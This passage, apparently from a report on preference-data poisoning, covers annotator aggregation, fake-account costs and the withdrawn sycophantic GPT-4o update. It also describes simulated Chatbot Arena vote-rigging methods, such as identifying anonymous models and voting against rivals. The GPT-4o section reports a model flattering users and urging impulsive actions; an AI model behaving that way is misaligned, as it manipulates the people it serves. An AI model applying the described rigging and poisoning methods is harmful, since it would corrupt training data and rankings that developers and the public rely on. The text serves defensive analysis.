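Methods that resist a few dishonest annotators also tend to ignore honest annotators who are in the minority. If 70% of annotators give informality a weight of 1 and 30% give it −1, the average weight is 0.4, but the median is 1, the same as if everyone agreed. Using majority labels likewise discards the dissenting votes before training.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers two answers that divide annotators almost evenly. A policy that maximises the fitted reward, without a penalty for leaving the reference policy, always gives the slightly more popular answer, so an attacker who can move a few votes can switch every response. This all-or-nothing result harms both minorities and security, so protecting one does not always mean sacrificing the other.

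Removing unreliable annotators can also change the outcome when nobody is attacking. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the more consistent half of the annotators rated answers 13 points more harmful on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic and ideological differences explained little or none of the inconsistency, so the filter did not simply remove a particular social group. Still, a developer using this filter would change the system's standard of harm, perhaps unintentionally. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), developers select annotators, check their work and combine their judgements in very different ways, and their technical reports often omit the reasons for these choices.

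One reply to the minority objection is to train separate models for groups with different tastes. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a protocol for deciding whom to interact with. Its guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, so groups with incompatible tastes can coexist. This works because members of different groups can make different decisions, whereas training a single chatbot policy for everyone still requires settling the conflict between their tastes. But small groups are easier to infiltrate. Four attackers are nearly 6% of 70 annotators, but if they join ten honest people, they make up 29% of the resulting group.

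Kim and colleagues instead try to give each group influence in proportion to its size. They also limit what a group can gain by misreporting. If a group makes up a share w of the population, manipulation can raise the probability of its favourite answer to at most γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ and γ₂ add up to 1. In the strictest version, γ₁ is 1 and a 10% group gets at most 10%. With γ₁ at 0.5, the same group could get up to 55%, so the protection depends heavily on γ₁. The random-annotator rule meets the strictest version, but a developer cannot apply it using pooled comparisons alone, because different mixes of groups can produce identical comparison data. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate which mixes are possible and choose a policy based on that estimate.

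Wojtowicz and colleagues make the annotators' weights explicit. In their method, the developer maximises average satisfaction but sets a floor below which no annotator's satisfaction may fall, which amounts to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise do worst. They tested this on the Community Alignment dataset, with preferences fitted for 2,387 annotators. Without a floor, some annotators did worse than they would have with randomly chosen answers. The floors prevented this but lowered average satisfaction, mainly because of a small number of people with unusual preferences. An attacker could exploit the floor by reporting extreme preferences, because the attacker's account would look like that of a badly served annotator and would receive extra weight.

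Neither proportional influence nor a floor can distinguish a sincere minority from an organised attack from their preferences alone. A developer can still vary the rules by subject, for example by letting a 10% group shape the tone of some answers but not letting any group that size decide whether the chatbot explains how to make a weapon.

### Fake accounts and identity checks

In practice, any limit on a person's influence applies to an account. Resnick and Sami prove that a recommender can withstand an attacker with unlimited accounts only by ignoring everything genuine raters contribute, which would make it useless. Giving every annotator equal weight regardless of how much they label adds to the incentive to open several accounts. The developer therefore has to make accounts hard for attackers to obtain.

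Under the cap of 500 labels per annotator, poisoning 5% of 330,000 labels takes 33 accounts. Suppose an identity check costs the developer $5 per annotator and raises the price of a convincing fake account to $200 (both figures are invented). The developer pays $3,300 to check 660 people, and the attacker pays $6,600. Lowering the cap to 50 labels multiplies both costs by ten, so a stricter cap makes an attack more expensive but doesn't change the ratio of the attacker's costs to the developer's. To improve that ratio, the developer has to make identities harder to fake without making checks more expensive. This calculation also leaves out the loss of feedback from some honest users, who will stop giving it if they have to prove who they are.

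Narrow attacks need far fewer accounts if the attacker can choose the tasks. One account could supply all 90 labels that promoted a chatbot answer and stay well under the cap. With majority voting over three labels, two accounts would be enough.

Identity checks don't stop real people from selling their votes. Resnick and Sami cite a market in which customers paid to have articles rated highly on Digg, a site that ranked news by users' votes. A bribed annotator may have a long record of honest work, and a reputation system would then give their false labels more weight.

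## What has been observed in deployed systems

People have paid for false votes on the website Digg, but there is much less evidence about manipulation of the preference data behind deployed AI systems. The best-documented failure, in ChatGPT, appears to have involved honest votes. The detailed figures on rigged chatbot rankings come from simulations that add false votes to old data.

### Two books on Amazon

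In late 2002, Amazon's page for *Six Steps to Spiritual Revival*, by the Christian broadcaster Pat Robertson, recommended a sex manual for gay men in its list of other items the book's customers had shopped for. According to Neowin's *Amazon gets naughty!*, software that tracked what visitors looked at and bought had generated the link, which Amazon removed. Yan and Van Roy cite the incident as an example of manipulation that may not have been commercially motivated.

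Christianity Today's *Seeking not to offend, Bush's holiday season doesn't leave anyone out* blamed the pairing on hackers making fun of Robertson. It quoted an Amazon spokeswoman who had told the news site CNET that the company had investigated the "rather curious juxtaposition". Deliberate manipulation is the likely explanation, but without a count of the visits behind the link, we can't tell how much effort such an attack takes. People noticed the pairing because it was absurd, but they probably wouldn't notice if a seller used the same trick to link a new cookbook to a popular one.

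### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes part of the change to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. User feedback probably amplified the shift, since it sometimes favours agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI thought that changes to the model's memory and the use of fresher data might also have contributed.

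An example with invented numbers shows how adding user votes as a signal can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and user votes score the flattering answer 1.5 points above the frank one. With a weight of 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.3 on user votes, the frank answer leads by 0.7 − 0.45 = 0.25. With the same scores but weights of 0.5 each, the flattering answer leads by 0.25. The weight on user votes also limits how much an attacker could gain by casting false ones.

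OpenAI's account does not mention fake accounts or coordinated voting, and it explains the update's behavior without them. If the votes were sincere, filtering out every false vote would not have changed the update. The episode is evidence of bias in feedback, but it does not show how many false votes would have the same effect. It does confirm that ordinary users' votes helped train a widely used model, which is the kind of access the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* relies on.

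Before release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, using measures that included their thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The results were good, as one would expect when the same kind of vote is used for both training and testing. An attacker could also exploit this overlap. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the update anyway.

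### Simulated vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena (later LMArena) is a public website that ranks language models by users' votes. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. It uses the votes to fit a Bradley-Terry score to each model.

An attacker first has to work out which model wrote which answer. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the words in each answer. With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers identified a target model more than 95% of the time. The researchers then simulated an attacker who votes only when the target appears. The table gives some of the results for highly ranked models.

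| Target model | Move | False votes | Prompts submitted | False votes as a share of the target's existing votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4th to 1st | 1,880 | 120,000 | 9.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 | 0.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 | 6.6% |

An attacker who votes only when the promoted model appears wastes most of their effort, because most prompts bring up other models. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, reduced this waste by voting in every battle. Suppose the attacker wants to promote model T, which is just behind model R. If the site shows R against a third model, X, a vote for X lowers R's score and may put T ahead. If the site shows X against a fourth model, Y, a vote for Y can also help. It lowers X's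 score, and if R owes its own score largely to wins over X, those wins count for less and R's score falls too.

Min, Pang and colleagues tested this on about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models. In an idealised version, the attacker knew which models were answering and cast 20,000 false votes. The targets typically started around 92nd place and rose by about ten places, compared with four when the attacker voted only in battles that included the target. They still rose by five or six places when they appeared in none of the new battles. The researchers also report that hundreds of votes can improve a ranking, presumably by a small amount, since the ten-place rise took about 2,000 votes per place.

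In a more realistic simulation with 25 models and 23,000 votes, the attacker had to guess the models' identities. Targets rose an average of five places when the attacker had the full voting history and three when it had only the published scores. The earlier *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) used more false votes and found that each of three test models moved by more than four places when 10% of votes were false.

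### What the site does about false votes

When Huang, Nasr and colleagues began working with the site's developers, the site already blocked bots, limited how often each visitor could vote and looked for malicious users. It also discarded votes on conversations where a model had revealed its name. By January 2025 the developers were adding a login and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs. These measures make an attack harder but not impossible. If each account could submit 100 prompts a day (an invented limit), 15 accounts could submit the 45,000 prompts in the first row of the table in a month.

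Min, Pang and colleagues tested further defences in simulation. One suspended any user who gave the same response in 100 consecutive battles, which removed 80% of the gain for an attacker who abstained whenever the target was absent. Another compared each user's votes with the normal pattern. Attackers who cast about a fifth of their votes normally cut the detection rate to 20% and lost less than 15% of their gain.

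The third defence discarded any vote against a model with more than a 70% chance of winning under the existing scores. Targets still rose six or seven places. Like a loss filter on preference data, this filter deletes honest minority votes, such as every vote for a weaker model in a matchup it wins 25% of the time.

LMArena's leaderboard policy of September 2025 requires at least 1,000 votes before a new model appears, though the site typically waits for more (LMArena, 2025). A small number of false votes can noticeably raise the score of a model listed near that minimum. If a model has won half of 1,000 battles against equally strong opponents, adding 35 false wins raises its score by about 12 points on the site's scale, provided that the opponents' scores stay fixed. A model with 20,000 votes would need 700 false wins for the same gain. The policy does not discuss bots or false votes.

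All these attacks were simulated, and in January 2025 the site's developers knew of no attempt to manipulate the real ranking. Unverified claims of rigging for betting profits have circulated online. *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, by Castle, a company that sells bot protection, describes a betting market that will pay out according to which company tops the site's text ranking at noon on 31 December 2026. Such a market gives even people with no connection to an AI company a financial motive to move the ranking for a few hours.

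Castle also describes a case in which fake activity did affect a public ranking. In June 2026 a song briefly topped Spotify's daily US chart, and a betting market paid out on the result. Spotify then removed more than 500,000 streams that it considered artificial, and the song fell to fourth. There is no public proof that a bettor was responsible. False preference labels can also be discovered too late, because deleting them after a developer has trained a model on them does not undo their effect on it.

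Rankings can also mislead without any false votes. A study of more than two million LMArena battles, reported in The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*, found that Meta had privately tested at least 27 versions of its models before releasing Llama 4. Publishing only the best result from several similar versions tends to select one whose score was raised by luck. LMArena disputes the study's claims. Under its September 2025 policy, a privately tested model's score remains preliminary until the released version has collected enough new votes.

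### Removing two votes

A close ranking can depend on a few votes even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. They used an influence function to pick candidate votes, then refitted the scores without them. Every reported change is therefore real, though the search might have missed a smaller set.

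In a public release of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two votes changed which model ranked first. The top two models were both versions of GPT-4, and the second-ranked one had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those two losses, it came first. Surprising results like these have the most influence, because a vote's pull on the scores equals the probability that the ranking model had given to the opposite result.

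An attacker cannot delete votes but can add them. Suppose the version of GPT-4 had a 90% chance of winning each of the two battles it lost. Deleting those losses removes a combined pull of 1.8. A new win over an equally strong model has a pull of 0.5, so about four false votes would have the same effect if the other models' scores barely moved. In the data that Huang, Nasr and colleagues used, moving the leader down to second place took 557 false votes, so the number needed varies greatly from one set of votes to another.

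The other rankings were less fragile, but in most of them the leader still depended on very few votes. Changing the leader took 28 of 29,845 votes in a ranking of models that handle images, 18 of 10,501 in one for web design, and 61 of 24,469 in one for search. The exception was MT-bench, where experts had judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. Changing its leader took 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was more robust because of its experts and questions. The set of models may matter as much, because MT-bench compared only six, and a ranking with wide gaps between models is hard to overturn whoever supplies the votes.

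### How a ranking differs from a reward model

A leaderboard is like a linear reward model with one feature for each AI model. Each model has a single score, whatever the prompt or answer. A false vote can affect another model's score only if a chain of head-to-head comparisons connects that model to the ones in the vote, and a model with no votes has no score. In a reward model, a false label can also change the scores of outputs that nobody has judged.

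The leaderboard is easier to protect than a reward model in one respect, because it has relatively few scores. In the data that Min, Pang and colleagues used, 1.7 million votes determined 129 scores, and each model appeared in about 26,000 votes on average. No model was as rare as the drug that appeared in five comparisons. A developer can also see every score in one table, whereas nobody can list every answer that a reward model might score too highly.

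In another respect, a leaderboard exaggerates the danger. When two models are nearly tied, a tiny change in score swaps their ranks, and the new leader may gain publicity and customers. Two votes have been found to be enough to change the leader. It doesn't follow that two false comparisons can noticeably change a chatbot, because the same tiny change in score would hardly affect policy training. For example, if false labels move one answer from 0.001 points behind another to 0.001 points ahead, and the penalty weight β is 0.1, the best policy's odds of giving that answer rise by only 2%.

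False votes on a leaderboard might still reach a reward model. LMArena periodically publishes part of its data and shares conversations with companies that test unreleased models there. According to The Decoder, companies can also collect prompts and preferences from battles involving their models. A developer who trained on those preferences would also train on any false votes among them, including votes cast only to win a bet.

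### Why an attack could go unreported

None of these cases is a confirmed poisoning of the reward model behind a deployed AI system. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. The public could see Amazon's odd recommendation and GPT-4o's flattery, but a narrow attack on preference data might change only the answers to a few questions. For an attack to become public, the developer has to notice the change, trace it to false labels, establish that they were deliberate and decide to publish. If 3% of attacks became public (an invented figure), there would be a 74% chance that ten attacks had produced no public report. A lack of reports is better evidence against large attacks with effects that outsiders would notice.

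Published information about how developers screen feedback could make the risk easier to judge. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it was changing how it collects and uses feedback to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That addresses the bias towards pleasing answers, but patient attackers could imitate satisfied long-term users. OpenAI's longer account lists improvements including better tests, more hands-on checks and an optional trial phase before release, but none concerns false votes. OpenAI may well screen votes without describing how, since a detailed description would help attackers avoid the filter. But a company can publish the scale of the problem without revealing its methods. Castle reports, for example, that in July 2026 Reddit said its systems were revoking nearly two million fake votes a day.
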